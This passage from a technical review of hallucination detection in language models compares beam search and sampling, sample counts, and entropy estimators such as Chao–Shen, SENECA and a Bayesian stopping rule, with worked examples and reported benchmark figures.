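Since beam search returns each string once, its counts carry no such evidence. With M = 3, it returns all three answers to question A and all three to question B, and the discrete semantic entropy is log 3 ≈ 1.10 for both. Weighting the answers by their probabilities recovers the exact entropies at T = 1, 0.39 and 1.08. Fadeeva and colleagues use the same idea to measure disagreement with the main answer. If bᵢ is the i-th answer in the beam and s(bᵢ, y) its similarity to the main answer y, their score is

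U = Σᵢ wᵢ (1 − s(bᵢ, y)), with wᵢ = p(bᵢ|x) / Σⱼ p(bⱼ|x)

Mixing decoding methods creates a similar problem. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) measures "decoding randomness" with answers from greedy decoding (always taking the top token), beam search, temperature sampling and top-k sampling. The share of these answers that fall into a cluster depends on the methods chosen as well as on the model.

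#### When a beam is more accurate than random draws

Beam search has no random error, but it ignores every answer outside the beam. Let m be the total probability of the answers in the beam, and δ the difference between the average disagreement inside and outside it. The weighted score is then off by (1 − m)δ. The average disagreement of M random draws has a standard error of σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation for a single draw. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that beam search is more accurate whenever

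(1 − m)δ < σ/√M

From this they derive a simpler rule, that m > 1 − 1/(2√M) is always sufficient, which gives a threshold of 0.842 for ten answers. The rule can fail because the derivation sets σ to its largest possible value, 0.5, and a smaller σ makes random sampling harder to beat. Suppose the beam holds 90% of the probability, every answer in it agrees with the main answer, and every answer outside it disagrees. The beam's error is then 0.10, while the standard error of ten random draws is 0.095. The threshold M/(M + 1), or 0.909 for ten answers, holds in every case because σ is never smaller than δ√(m(1 − m)).

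Only 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions met even the more lenient threshold. For the rest, whether beam search helps is a question for experiments.

#### Measured results

Fadeeva and colleagues compared beam search with ordinary sampling on six question-answering datasets and six models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with ten answers per question. Their main measure is the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR), the share of the possible improvement that a detector achieves when the most uncertain answers are withheld first. A random order scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1.

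Beam search raised the PRR of the disagreement score for all six models, by 0.03 on average. PRR rose from 0.505 to 0.543 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.477 to 0.478 for the base version of Qwen 3 8B. The reported margins of error range from about 0.02 to 0.07, so most of the individual gains are uncertain, but their consistent direction is harder to attribute to chance. The advantage was clearest for short answers and became negligible at about seven tokens. The tests capped answers at 20 tokens, so they did not measure the effect on paragraph-length answers.

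A smaller test on subsets of 500 questions separates the effect of the beam from the effect of the weights. The figures are PRRs for the disagreement score on base models.

| Source of ten answers | Gemma, TriviaQA | Gemma, CoQA | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at T = 1 | 0.742 | 0.465 | 0.599 | 0.431 |
| Sampling, best of six temperatures | 0.742 | 0.468 | 0.610 | 0.451 |
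| Beam search, equal weights | 0.765 | 0.536 | 0.668 | 0.470 |
| Beam search, probability weights | 0.771 | 0.561 | 0.623 | 0.502 |
| Diverse beam search, worst of eight settings | 0.753 | 0.493 | 0.591 | 0.395 |
| Diverse beam search, best of eight settings | 0.770 | 0.547 | 0.631 | 0.466 |

Beam search did better than sampling at every temperature tested, even with equal weights, so probability weighting alone cannot explain its advantage. Equal weights may work because the most probable strings for a well-known answer are often paraphrases of it, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The share of the beam that agrees with the main answer is then informative, although it doesn't estimate a probability.

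The comparison is slightly biased against sampling at temperatures other than 1 because the correction for those samples is only approximate. Fadeeva and colleagues weighted them in proportion to p(y|x)^(1 − 1/T), which assumes that temperature is applied to the whole answer, but samplers apply it to each token separately.

For semantic entropy, the benefit of beam search is less clear. With Gemma, the average PRR rose from 0.401 to 0.472, but the sampled version counted every cluster equally, while the beam version weighted clusters by probability. Aichberger and colleagues' results show that this change alone can improve detection considerably. A score based on the average disagreement between pairs of answers, whose formula differed only in the added weights, barely changed (0.469 against 0.467).

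### Diverse beam search

The answers in a beam are often nearly identical. Diverse beam search divides the beam into groups and penalises a group for choosing tokens that earlier groups chose at the same step. The penalty makes the wording more varied, but it does not depend on meaning.

Fadeeva and colleagues found that ordinary beam search with probability weights did better than diverse beam search in most settings. The best of eight diverse settings beat it only for Llama on TriviaQA, and only slightly. In experiments by Aichberger and colleagues, diverse beam search did much worse than random sampling on TruthfulQA and CoQA, and about as well on TriviaQA, which has the shortest answers.

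The penalty can also distort the reported probabilities. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) measured the negative log-probability of single answers under several decoding methods. With Llama-2-7B-Chat on TriviaQA, the average was 8.4 under greedy decoding and 1,752 under diverse beam search. The second value is implausibly large for a short answer scored by the model alone, so the software probably included the penalty in the score. Anyone who weights diverse beams by probability should recompute the probabilities with the unmodified model.

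### Whether extra meanings improve detection

SDLG and diverse beam search are based on the premise that finding more meanings makes errors easier to detect. This is true only if the extra meanings appear more often on questions that the model gets wrong. If the number of clusters rose by 74% on every question, a detector that counts clusters would still rank the questions in the same order.

The CoQA results fit this concern, since SDLG found 74% more clusters there without improving AUROC. The extra meanings may have appeared about as often on questions the model answered correctly as on those it got wrong, or they may have had too little weight to change the entropy much. The average cluster count doesn't show which explanation is right, because it combines right and wrong answers. Separate counts for the two groups would test the premise directly.

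Experiments that vary temperature give similar evidence. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) sampled answers at five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures generally reduced the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single cluster, but they did not consistently improve AUROC, and the best temperature depended on the dataset.

In some tasks, answers with different meanings can all be correct. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) tested chain-of-thought decoding, which explores several lines of reasoning. On programming tasks, this method raised semantic entropy by 29.4%, and the programs worked better. The result shows that disagreement can rise while errors fall, but it doesn't measure detection because it compares decoding methods rather than right and wrong answers.

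If the model has room to correct itself, as in the Einstein example, SDLG's forced substitutions should create new meanings more often when it doesn't know the answer. A one- or two-word answer may end before the model can correct itself, in which case the forced token creates a new meaning whether or not the model knew the answer. This could partly explain why SDLG gained most on TruthfulQA, where the answers are whole sentences.

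## Experiments that vary the number of samples

Drawing more samples is a simpler way to find alternative answers than searching for them. Most published curves of detection performance against sample count rise quickly over the first few samples and then flatten, as theory predicts, but they flatten at different points, and one falls. The 2023 curves come from older models such as GPT-3 and OPT, so they are better evidence for the general pattern than for the right number of samples on a current model. The section on current models covers a 2026 test.

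### Early curves

Manakul and colleagues drew up to 20 samples for each of 238 encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. They tested how well each variant of SelfCheckGPT ranked the passages by accuracy, using human ratings as the standard. Performance rose smoothly with the number of samples, but the gains shrank.

In the variant where a language model judges whether each sample supports a sentence, with ChatGPT as the judge, the Pearson correlation with the human ratings was 78.32 (out of 100) at N = 20 and 76.47 at N = 4. Using a fifth of the samples lowered the correlation by less than two points.

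The two runs seem comparable apart from N. Both used the same judge and the same GPT-3 passages, and Manakul and colleagues reduced N only to save money. Their verdicts at N = 4 total 7,632, or four for each of the 1,908 sentences, so they left no sentences out. With 238 passages, a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The standard error of the difference between the runs is smaller because both cover the same passages. However, we can't tell from one pair of runs whether a different set of four samples would have done as well.

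The choice of judge mattered more than the number of samples. At N = 4, replacing ChatGPT with GPT-3 lowered the correlation to 73.11, and the two judges disagreed on 18% of the verdicts. ChatGPT with four samples also did better than an entailment classifier with twenty (74.14).

With few samples, whole passages are also easier to rank than single sentences. An average passage has eight sentences, so at N = 4 its score is the average of 32 verdicts. A single sentence gets only four verdicts, so it can have only five different scores if the judge always answers yes or no. A detector that flags individual sentences may therefore need more samples than these correlations suggest.

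The n-gram variant needed the most samples before its curve flattened. It counts how often words or short phrases occur in the samples and the main answer, rather than using a judge. In its simplest version, a sentence's score depends on its rarest word. A correct word that appears in a fifth of all samples is missing from a set of four 41% of the time, but from a set of twenty only 1% of the time. With few samples, many correct sentences will contain at least one word that is missing from the samples, and so look suspicious.

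Kuhn and colleagues found that extra samples helped semantic entropy more than length-normalised entropy on both TriviaQA and CoQA. They think this is because only semantic entropy merges different phrasings of the same answer. They conclude that fewer than 20 samples are often enough.

The Oxford group's choice of ten answers per question rests on fairly narrow evidence. The group tested up to 20 answers on CoQA, with OPT models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, and found no significant gain beyond ten. It then used ten for TriviaQA as well, where answers vary more. Ten answers from the largest model formed an average of 1.27 clusters of meaning on CoQA when the model was right and 1.77 when it was wrong, compared with 1.89 and 3.89 on TriviaQA. Capturing more possible meanings generally requires more samples, so a number sufficient for CoQA may be too low for TriviaQA. Bugs that the group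 later found in its 2023 code may also have affected the CoQA results for different sample counts.

### Do five samples nearly match ten?

A common rule of thumb is that five samples work nearly as well as ten. One source is the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, who advise that about five are plenty but give no curve or figures to support this.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect of sample count by computing the area under the accuracy-rejection curve with N = 3, 5, 10 and 20 answers per question. The table shows how many points each increase in N added, averaged over TriviaQA and CoQA with LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and OPT. As in their temperature test, the agreement score uses only the text of the answers, while semantic entropy also uses token probabilities.

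| Increase in N | Agreement score | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 to 10 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The rule of thumb fits semantic entropy much better than the agreement score, which gained almost as much when N rose from 5 to 10 as when it rose from 3 to 5. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, the agreement score covered 82% of the gap between ordinary accuracy and the ceiling at N = 5, 89% at N = 10 and 93% at N = 20. The agreement score probably benefits more from extra answers because it doesn't use token probabilities and so depends on how often answers recur.

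A score that plateaus early can end up better or worse than one that plateaus later. On TriviaQA with LLaMA, semantic entropy and the agreement score were close at N = 3, but agreement was well ahead at N = 20 (85.3 against 79.2). With LLaMA 2, semantic entropy reached 93.3 at N = 3, slightly higher than the agreement score at N = 20.

The ceiling hardly changes with N (87.00 at N = 3 and 87.03 at N = 20 for LLaMA on TriviaQA). This suggests that Lin and colleagues graded the same answers throughout and changed only how many answers the detector could use. Differences in test difficulty are therefore unlikely to explain the gains.

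### Long answers checked fact by fact

*FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) splits long answers into facts such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). In one variant, a language model checks each fact against each sampled answer, and the fact's score is the share of samples that don't support it. Another variant also extracts facts from the samples and counts how many samples contain the same fact. A sentence can then take the score of its most doubtful fact.

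One study varied the number of samples, N, from 1 to 20 and measured how well its scores identified hallucinated sentences. On the GPT-3 passages from the SelfCheckGPT study, performance rose steeply up to about five samples and then slowly up to twenty. SelfCheckGPT followed a similar curve when the study reran it. On FavaMultiSamples, a dataset the study built from 460 answers to more varied questions, performance fell as N increased.

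Sawczyn and colleagues explain the fall by saying that detectors with few samples flag normal variation as hallucination, and that more samples make the scores more conservative and better calibrated. But calibration alone can't explain the fall, because their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends only on the order of the scores, as AUROC does.

Tied scores are another possible explanation. With one or two samples, many sentences have the same score, so the precision-recall curve has only a few points. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated sentences that the detector flags. If the evaluation software joins the points with straight lines, starting from a precision of 1 at a recall of 0, the computed area under the curve can be far too large.

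For example, a useless detector that gives every sentence the same score would get an area of (1 + 0.217)/2 = 0.61 on FavaMultiSamples, where 21.7% of the sentences are hallucinated. The best method in the main tests got 0.49. The curve could therefore fall simply because extra samples break the ties. In the GPT-3 passages, where 73% of the sentences are hallucinated, the useless detector would get 0.86. This is below the best fact-level method's 0.92, so that curve could still rise. Sawczyn and colleagues warn that a constant score can produce a high area and that the fall may not mean worse detection.

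One of the two models that wrote the answers in FavaMultiSamples, an early version of GPT-3.5, was no longer available, so Sawczyn and colleagues drew the samples for its answers from a later version. For those answers, more samples give a more precise measure of how far the later version's samples disagree with the earlier version's answers, which may differ from the earlier version's own uncertainty.

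Both curves use sentence scores, even though the method scores each fact. So they don't show how many samples are needed to judge a single fact.

### Why the curves flatten at different points

Whether extra samples help can depend on how the answers are compared. Lin and colleagues also tested the number of meaning clusters as a score. For OPT on TriviaQA, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve was 39.6 at N = 3, 41.5 at N = 5 and N = 10, and 39.5 at N = 20. A cluster count gives a rare meaning or a clustering mistake the same weight as the model's main answer, and larger samples contain more rare meanings and clustering mistakes. For LLaMA 2, the score kept improving up to N = 20, possibly because the model's lower temperature and top-p of 0.9 removed most of the nonsensical answers.

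Answer length matters because a long answer has more facts that a sample can leave out by chance. Suppose a sentence contains three correct facts, each independently missing from a sampled answer 10% of the time. If the sentence's score is the highest of its three fact scores, it averages 0.27 at N = 1, 0.21 at N = 5 and 0.16 at N = 20, although each fact's true score is 0.10. For a sentence with ten such facts, the average is 0.65 at N = 1 and 0.21 at N = 20. With very few samples, a detector that uses the highest score can therefore mistakenly flag sentences just because they contain many facts. Averaging the scores has the opposite effect, which is why whole passages in the SelfCheckGPT study needed so few samples.

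The number of meanings among the answers depends on the model as well as the question. When N rose from 5 to 20, Lin and colleagues' agreement score covered 13 percentage points more of the gap for OPT, 11 for LLaMA, 9 for LLaMA 2 and 8 for gpt-3.5-turbo, averaged over three datasets. The gain varied much less between datasets, averaging 10 or 11 points on each. The newer models may have spread their answers over fewer meanings, although LLaMA 2's different sampling settings could explain part of its result.

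### What extra samples cost

A detector that samples N answers needs N generations on top of the main answer. If it compares every pair of sampled answers, it also needs N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 10 at N = 5, 45 at N = 10 and 190 at N = 20. Going from five answers to twenty multiplies the generations by 4 and the comparisons by 19. An entailment classifier has to check each pair in both directions, so at these sizes it runs up to 20, 90 or 380 times.

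Kuhn and colleagues reduce this number by comparing each new answer with only one representative of each existing cluster. If all the answers mean the same, N − 1 comparisons are enough. With k clusters, the worst case is that the first k answers all differ, which takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, and that each of the other N − k answers is then compared with all k representatives. The maximum is therefore

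k(k − 1)/2 + k(N − k)

| N | All pairs | One cluster | Two clusters, at most | Four clusters, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 17 | 30 |
| 20 | 190 | 19 | 37 | 70 |

With a fixed number of clusters, the number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to N. The saving is small at N = 5 and disappears if every answer has a different meaning. Clustering therefore takes the most comparisons on questions where the model is guessing.

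This shortcut assumes that if answer A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Entailment classifiers' judgments sometimes violate this assumption, so the clusters can depend on the order of the comparisons. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this but saw no noticeable problem in practice. The shortcut doesn't work for Lin and colleagues' agreement score, which uses the similarity of every pair. Scores that compare each sampled answer only with the main answer don't need the shortcut.

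The time and money needed to compare samples depend on the model that compares them. On Lin and colleagues' hardware, generating 20 answers took 2 to 11 seconds per question, while 380 runs of a small entailment classifier took about 0.8 seconds. Comparisons are much more expensive with a large language model. Manakul and colleagues estimated that judging all their sentences against 20 samples would cost about $200 with GPT-3 and $20 with ChatGPT, at the prices of the time.

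Checking individual facts requires more language-model calls. The GPT-3 passages average 8 sentences, and Sawczyn and colleagues extracted about 23 facts per passage. With these averages, their formulas give the following numbers of calls per passage, not counting sample generation.

| Method | N = 5 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with a language model as judge | 40 | 160 |
| Each fact checked against each sample | 125 | 470 |
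| Facts extracted from each sample and counted | 15 | 30 |

The counting variant needs only one additional call per sample, however many facts the main answer contains, but it detects only exact matches between facts. On the GPT-3 passages it reached an area of 0.88, compared with 0.92 for checking each fact against each sample.

### Average performance and single scores

When a curve flattens, the detector's average performance has stopped improving, but the score for a single question can still change from one set of samples to the next. Suppose a detector flags a main answer when fewer than 70% of the sampled answers agree with it, and each sampled answer agrees with probability 0.8. If the detector runs twice, the two decisions differ 39% of the time at N = 5, 21% at N = 10 and 16% at N = 20. AUROC can be nearly the same in both runs because scores that are too high largely offset scores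 that are too low across thousands of questions, but this averaging doesn't help someone deciding whether to trust one answer.

Few papers repeat the sampling to measure this instability. Lin and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and report a spread of only 0.06 points for the agreement score with LLaMA on TriviaQA at N = 20. But the runs used the same sampled answers and differed only in which 1,000 questions were set aside for tuning, so the spread doesn't include the variation that new answers would cause.

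Researchers who have stored 20 answers per question could measure this variation for small N without generating more. They could divide the answers into four sets of five, score each set, and count how often the four decisions differ. Comparing the AUROC of the four sets would also show whether the gain from using ten answers instead of five is larger than the differences between sets of five.

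## Estimators and stopping rules that save samples

Generating extra answers takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tried to get more out of the few that a detector already draws. Some correct the entropy for meanings missing from the sample, some stop sampling once the score is precise enough, and one reduces the compute needed to generate each answer. Most of this work aims at a more accurate entropy estimate, but that doesn't guarantee better detection (see the section on small samples), so researchers also need to show that each method catches more errors.

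### Correcting for meanings the sample missed

Plug-in entropy is too low on average, partly because it assigns zero probability to meanings that weren't sampled. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species a small sample has missed, and their corrections can also be used in hallucination detection.

If ten answers form clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the Good–Turing method estimates the total probability of unseen meanings as the share of answers that are alone in their cluster, here 2/10 = 0.2. This works because, when each answer is compared with the other nine, only the two singletons have a meaning not found among the others, so the tenth answer brings a new meaning in two cases out of ten. Strictly, this estimates the probability of meanings missed by nine answers, so it is slightly too high for ten.

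The remaining probability, C = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, is the estimated coverage. Dividing the four observed meanings by 0.8 gives an estimated total of five. The Chao–Shen estimator uses the same coverage to correct the entropy:

1. Multiply each cluster's observed share by C to get an adjusted probability p.
2. Calculate −p log p for each cluster.
3. Divide the result by 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, the chance that a meaning with probability p appears at least once in ten answers.
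4. Add up the results.

| Cluster size | Observed share | Adjusted p | −p log p | Chance of appearing | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.352 | 0.999 | 0.353 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.293 | 0.825 | 0.355 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.566 | 0.357 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.566 | 0.357 |

The total is 1.42 nats, compared with 1.09 uncorrected and 1.24 with the Miller–Madow correction. The division in step 3 accounts for unseen meanings. A meaning with probability 0.08 appears in only 57% of sets of ten samples, so step 3 gives each one that does appear a weight of about 1.8.

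For clusters of 4, 3 and 3, which have the same uncorrected entropy, Chao–Shen gives only 1.11 because there are no singletons.

Estimating the number of meanings is harder than estimating the entropy. Dividing the number of seen meanings by C is accurate only if the unseen meanings are, on average, as probable as the seen ones. Question D from the section on small samples has one leading meaning with probability 0.8 and twenty others with 0.01 each. A typical set of ten answers splits 8, 1 and 1, which gives an estimate of 3.75 meanings instead of 21. The Chao–Shen entropy for the same set is 1.00, close to the true 1.10, while the uncorrected estimate is 0.64.

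Averaged over all possible sets of ten samples, the Chao–Shen estimator gives an entropy of 0.93 for question D and 0.64 for question C, whose two meanings have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The uncorrected estimates average 0.62 for both questions, so the correction restores the right order, with D above C.

The correction also amplifies the effect of clustering mistakes, because these mistakes often create singletons. In the earlier example, where one of ten identical answers was wrongly separated, the entropy is 0.53 with the correction and 0.33 without it.

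### A test against a hundred answers

McCabe and colleagues tested these corrections on five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. They used questions from HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0, BioASQ and POTATO, a set of 131 questions they wrote themselves, some with hundreds of acceptable answers. They sampled ten answers per question at T = 1 and compared each entropy estimate with a reference calculated from 100 answers.

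They also propose a hybrid estimator, which combines Good–Turing with a measure by Lin and colleagues that avoids all-or-nothing clusters. This measure treats the answers as points in a network and links each pair with a strength equal to the entailment classifier's probability that they match. It is

U = Σᵢ max(0, 1 − λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how strongly the points are connected. If the answers fall into cleanly separated groups, U equals the number of groups. Partial matches give values in between.

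The hybrid estimates the number of meanings as the larger of U and the Good–Turing estimate. If all ten answers differ, the Good–Turing formula divides by zero, so the hybrid uses U alone. It then replaces the coverage C in the Chao–Shen formula with the number of observed clusters divided by this estimate. In the example with clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1, a U of 4.5 would leave the estimate at five meanings and the entropy at 1.42. A U of 6 would lower the coverage to 0.67 but raise the entropy only to 1.45.

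The table shows the mean squared error of each entropy estimate, averaged over the five models.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

The hybrid had the lowest error for all 20 model-dataset pairs and reduced the uncorrected error by 31% to 64%. For Gemma-3-12B on BioASQ, the error fell from 1.79 to 0.69. The square root of 0.69 is 0.83, which is still a large typical error for a score whose uncorrected maximum is 2.30 with ten answers (assuming natural logarithms).

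#### Is the reference right?

The true entropy of a language model's answers is unknown, so McCabe and colleagues use the estimate from 100 answers as the reference. This reference weights the clusters by token probabilities, but it has the same kind of bias as the estimates compared with it. By the first-order formula, plug-in entropy from 100 answers is still about 0.10 too low for a question with 21 possible meanings. The reference also cannot exceed log 100 ≈ 4.61, while one POTATO question has 722 acceptable answers, which would give an entropy of 6.58 if they were all equally likely. On such questions, the uncorrected estimate is even further from the true entropy than the table shows, and an estimate above the reference may be closer to the true entropy than the reference is.

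Clustering mistakes push the reference in the opposite direction. Suppose all the answers to a question mean the same, so the true entropy is 0, but the classifier wrongly puts 5% of them in clusters of their own. Counting clusters then gives an average entropy of 0.16 with ten answers and 0.28 with a hundred, so the larger sample's estimate is further from 0. An estimator that raises the score from 0.16 towards 0.28 would appear to be an improvement in this test, although it would only be predicting more of the classifier's mistakes.

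The results therefore show that the hybrid predicts well the same pipeline's output with ten times as many answers. This is useful to someone who trusts the pipeline but can't generate 100 answers. The results are weaker evidence that the hybrid measures the model's actual uncertainty.

#### Did better estimates find more wrong answers?

McCabe and colleagues tested detection separately, using main answers generated at T = 0.1. They compared every pair of methods by AUROC on each model and dataset, and ranked the methods by how often they won, allowing for the uncertainty in each AUROC.

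The hybrid entropy was the most accurate of the entropy estimators and also the best detector among them, ahead of the version that uses token probabilities. Two estimates of the number of meanings, U and the hybrid count, did better still. These two and kernel language entropy, which also uses graded similarities between answers, were the three methods that could plausibly rank first.

U had the highest estimated strength of all, although it does not correct for unseen meanings, so a coverage correction cannot explain its success. A likely reason is that U can take values between whole numbers, which lets it separate questions that have the same cluster sizes. Chao–Shen cannot separate such questions, and it still gives every single-cluster question a score of zero.

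The ranking counts wins regardless of their size, so a method that beat every rival by 0.001 would come first. The ranking alone doesn't show how many more wrong answers a user would catch.

The hybrid count can also rank questions in the wrong order. Ten answers in clusters of 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 get a Good–Turing estimate of 6 × 10/5 = 12 meanings. If all ten answers differ, the hybrid uses U, which cannot exceed 10. A question on which half the answers agree therefore scores as more uncertain than one on which no two agree. This matters little if the operator flags both questions, but it could mislead someone who checks only the highest scores.

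### SENECA and the missing mass

Good–Turing estimates the unseen probability, or missing mass, from singletons alone. The estimate is zero when the sample has no singletons and one when it has only singletons. SENECA, an estimator by McCabe and Huang, instead uses the sizes of all the clusters to find a missing mass that is consistent with the sample.

Suppose the missing mass is m. The observed meanings then hold 1 − m of the probability, so SENECA multiplies each observed share p̂ₖ by 1 − m. It divides m equally among v unseen meanings, where v comes from a separate estimate of the number of possible meanings. These probabilities imply how much N new answers would be expected to miss:

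μ(m) = (1 − m) Σₖ p̂ₖ (1 − (1 − m)p̂ₖ)ᴺ + m(1 − m/v)ᴺ

The first part is the probability that a new sample would miss among the observed meanings, and the second is the probability that it would miss among the unseen ones. SENECA chooses the m for which μ(m) = m, so that the assumed missing mass equals the predicted one. It then uses 1 − m as the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula.

For clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1 with one unseen meaning, SENECA gives a missing mass of m ≈ 0.13, compared with 0.20 from Good–Turing, but the entropy hardly changes (1.41 against 1.42). For clusters of 4, 3 and 3, again with one unseen meaning, SENECA gives about 0.05, while Good–Turing gives 0.

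McCabe and Huang compared SENECA with established estimators on 72 artificial distributions whose true entropies they could calculate. Each distribution had between 2 and 50 possible labels, which correspond to meanings. They drew ten items from each distribution 1,000 times.

SENECA had the lowest average error for every type of distribution when there were more possible labels than draws. When there were at most ten labels, it usually ranked first or second, but the older James–Stein estimator did particularly well. James–Stein mixes the observed shares with a uniform distribution over all the labels, which works well when most labels have already appeared.

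The older estimator is therefore reasonable for questions with few possible answers, such as yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. SENECA is safer for open questions, where nobody knows in advance whether there are fewer possible meanings than the ten sampled answers. Even for open questions, though, Chao–Shen is much simpler to compute and gives almost the same entropy in the first example above.

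The simulations avoid the problem of an uncertain reference, but they label every item correctly, which an entailment classifier can't do with answers. In a separate test on wrong answers from language models, better entropy estimation led to a competitive detector. A specialised variant called SENECA-U had the third-highest overall AUROC, and only one other entropy-based method ranked higher.

### A Bayesian estimate that also uses token probabilities

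The methods described so far use the sampled answers' meanings and, in one case, their similarity. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, add the model's probability for each answer. They also calculate how uncertain the entropy estimate is and use this to decide when to stop sampling.

#### From a prior to an entropy

The method starts with a belief about how the probability might be distributed over the possible meanings. This prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of proportions. Its parameter α acts like a number of imaginary answers added to each meaning before sampling starts. With K possible meanings and cₖ sampled answers in cluster k, the updated belief gives an average entropy of

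E[h] = ψ(N + Kα + 1) − Σₖ ((cₖ + α)/(N + Kα)) ψ(cₖ + α + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm.

The result depends heavily on K, the number of possible meanings. With α = 1 and clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the average entropy is 1.13 if K is four, 1.27 if it is five and 1.82 if it is ten. Since K is unknown, Ciosek and colleagues use a separate set of questions to estimate how often each number of meanings occurs. They calculate the entropy for every K compatible with the sample and average the results, using these frequencies as weights.

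This step needs extra samples but no reference answers. The experiments used 200 of the 1,000 questions in each dataset for it, and the group had generated 100 answers to every question. The reported savings count only the answers drawn for the test questions and leave out the samples used in this step.

#### What one answer's probability reveals

A meaning's probability must be at least the sum of the probabilities of the different strings found for it. In the earlier example about the capital of France, once "Paris" (probability 0.5) and "It's Paris" (0.4) have both appeared, their shared meaning must have a probability of at least 0.9. If there are only two possible meanings, this lowers the maximum entropy from 0.69 to 0.33. The Bayesian estimator discards every distribution that breaks such a limit and averages over the rest by simulation.

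The same limit lets the method work with a single answer. If that answer has a probability of 0.95, the entropy must be low, but a probability of 0.05 barely constrains it, because many other strings may have the same meaning. Ciosek and colleagues describe the probability limits as key to their good results.

The limits are valid only if the probabilities come from the distribution that produced the answers. The experiments sample at T = 1, where the usual log-probabilities match that distribution. At T = 0.5, log-probabilities reported at T = 1 could give wrong limits. Users of an interface that returns only text cannot use the limits.

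#### When to stop

After each answer, the method updates both the average entropy and its variance. Part of the variance comes from not knowing the meanings' probabilities and part from not knowing K. Sampling continues until the total variance falls below a chosen limit γ, and a lower γ requires more answers on average. An early manuscript reverses the inequality in this rule, which would stop sampling while the estimate was still imprecise.

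Ciosek and colleagues say that harder questions get more answers. "Harder" here means that the entropy is still uncertain, which is different from a question being likely to have a wrong answer. The difference matters when a question has two possible meanings, as this example with α = 1 shows:

| Five sampled answers | Average entropy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Split 3–2 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
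| All agree | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| All agree, and their strings have a total probability of 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

With γ = 0.01, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.1, sampling stops after the 3–2 split but continues when all five answers agree. This is because entropy changes little as their probabilities shift when two meanings are about equally likely, but changes quickly when one is rare. Extra answers are useful when all five agree because the agreement could easily be an accident. If the token probabilities confirm that the leading meaning is common, sampling can stop in this case too.

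#### How many answers the method saves

According to the published paper, the method needed 53% as many answers as Farquhar and colleagues' method to reach the same AUROC. With the usual ten answers as the baseline, that is a little over five on average. An earlier manuscript gave 59%, and the abstract, otherwise unchanged, doesn't explain the new figure.

The manuscript gives detailed results for three models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B) on four datasets. The table shows the average AUROC over these 12 combinations when every question gets the same number of answers. Semantic entropy here uses length-normalised token probabilities.

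| N | Bayesian estimator | Discrete semantic entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.703 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.749 | 0.677 | 0.685 |
| 5 | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.765 |

The advantage over discrete semantic entropy shrinks from 0.07 with two answers to less than 0.02 with five. Detection improves slowly beyond five answers, so an estimator with a slightly higher AUROC can match one that uses several more answers. This helps explain how a modest improvement can halve the sample count.

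The Bayesian estimator beat discrete semantic entropy in all 12 combinations at N = 5, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Single comparisons are less certain than the reported error margins imply, because those margins come from redrawing the answers to the same 800 test questions. They are exactly zero for a baseline that uses no sampled answers. With 800 different questions, an AUROC near 0.75 could easily change by 0.02 or 0.03.

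Varying the number of answers by question generally helped further. Ciosek and colleagues compared this adaptive version with two simpler detectors, P(True) and the log-probability of a low-temperature answer. They report that it outperformed both at every average sample count for the two Llama models, but needed at least three answers per question to do so for Mistral.

Their experiments don't show whether more accurate entropy estimates caused the better detection, because they judge the estimates by AUROC and report no error against a reference. With a single answer, the Bayesian score mostly reflects how probable that answer is. This measure of confidence can tell apart questions whose sampled answers all agree, so the gain may come from the added token probabilities as much as from better entropy estimation.

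They also fixed two bugs in the code by Farquhar and colleagues. The entailment classifier occasionally put two copies of the same string in different clusters, and the code did not store the probability of the token that ends an answer. The second bug could make the probabilities of different answers add up to more than 1, making the Bayesian limits impossible to satisfy. Anyone adding this estimator to older code should check for both bugs.

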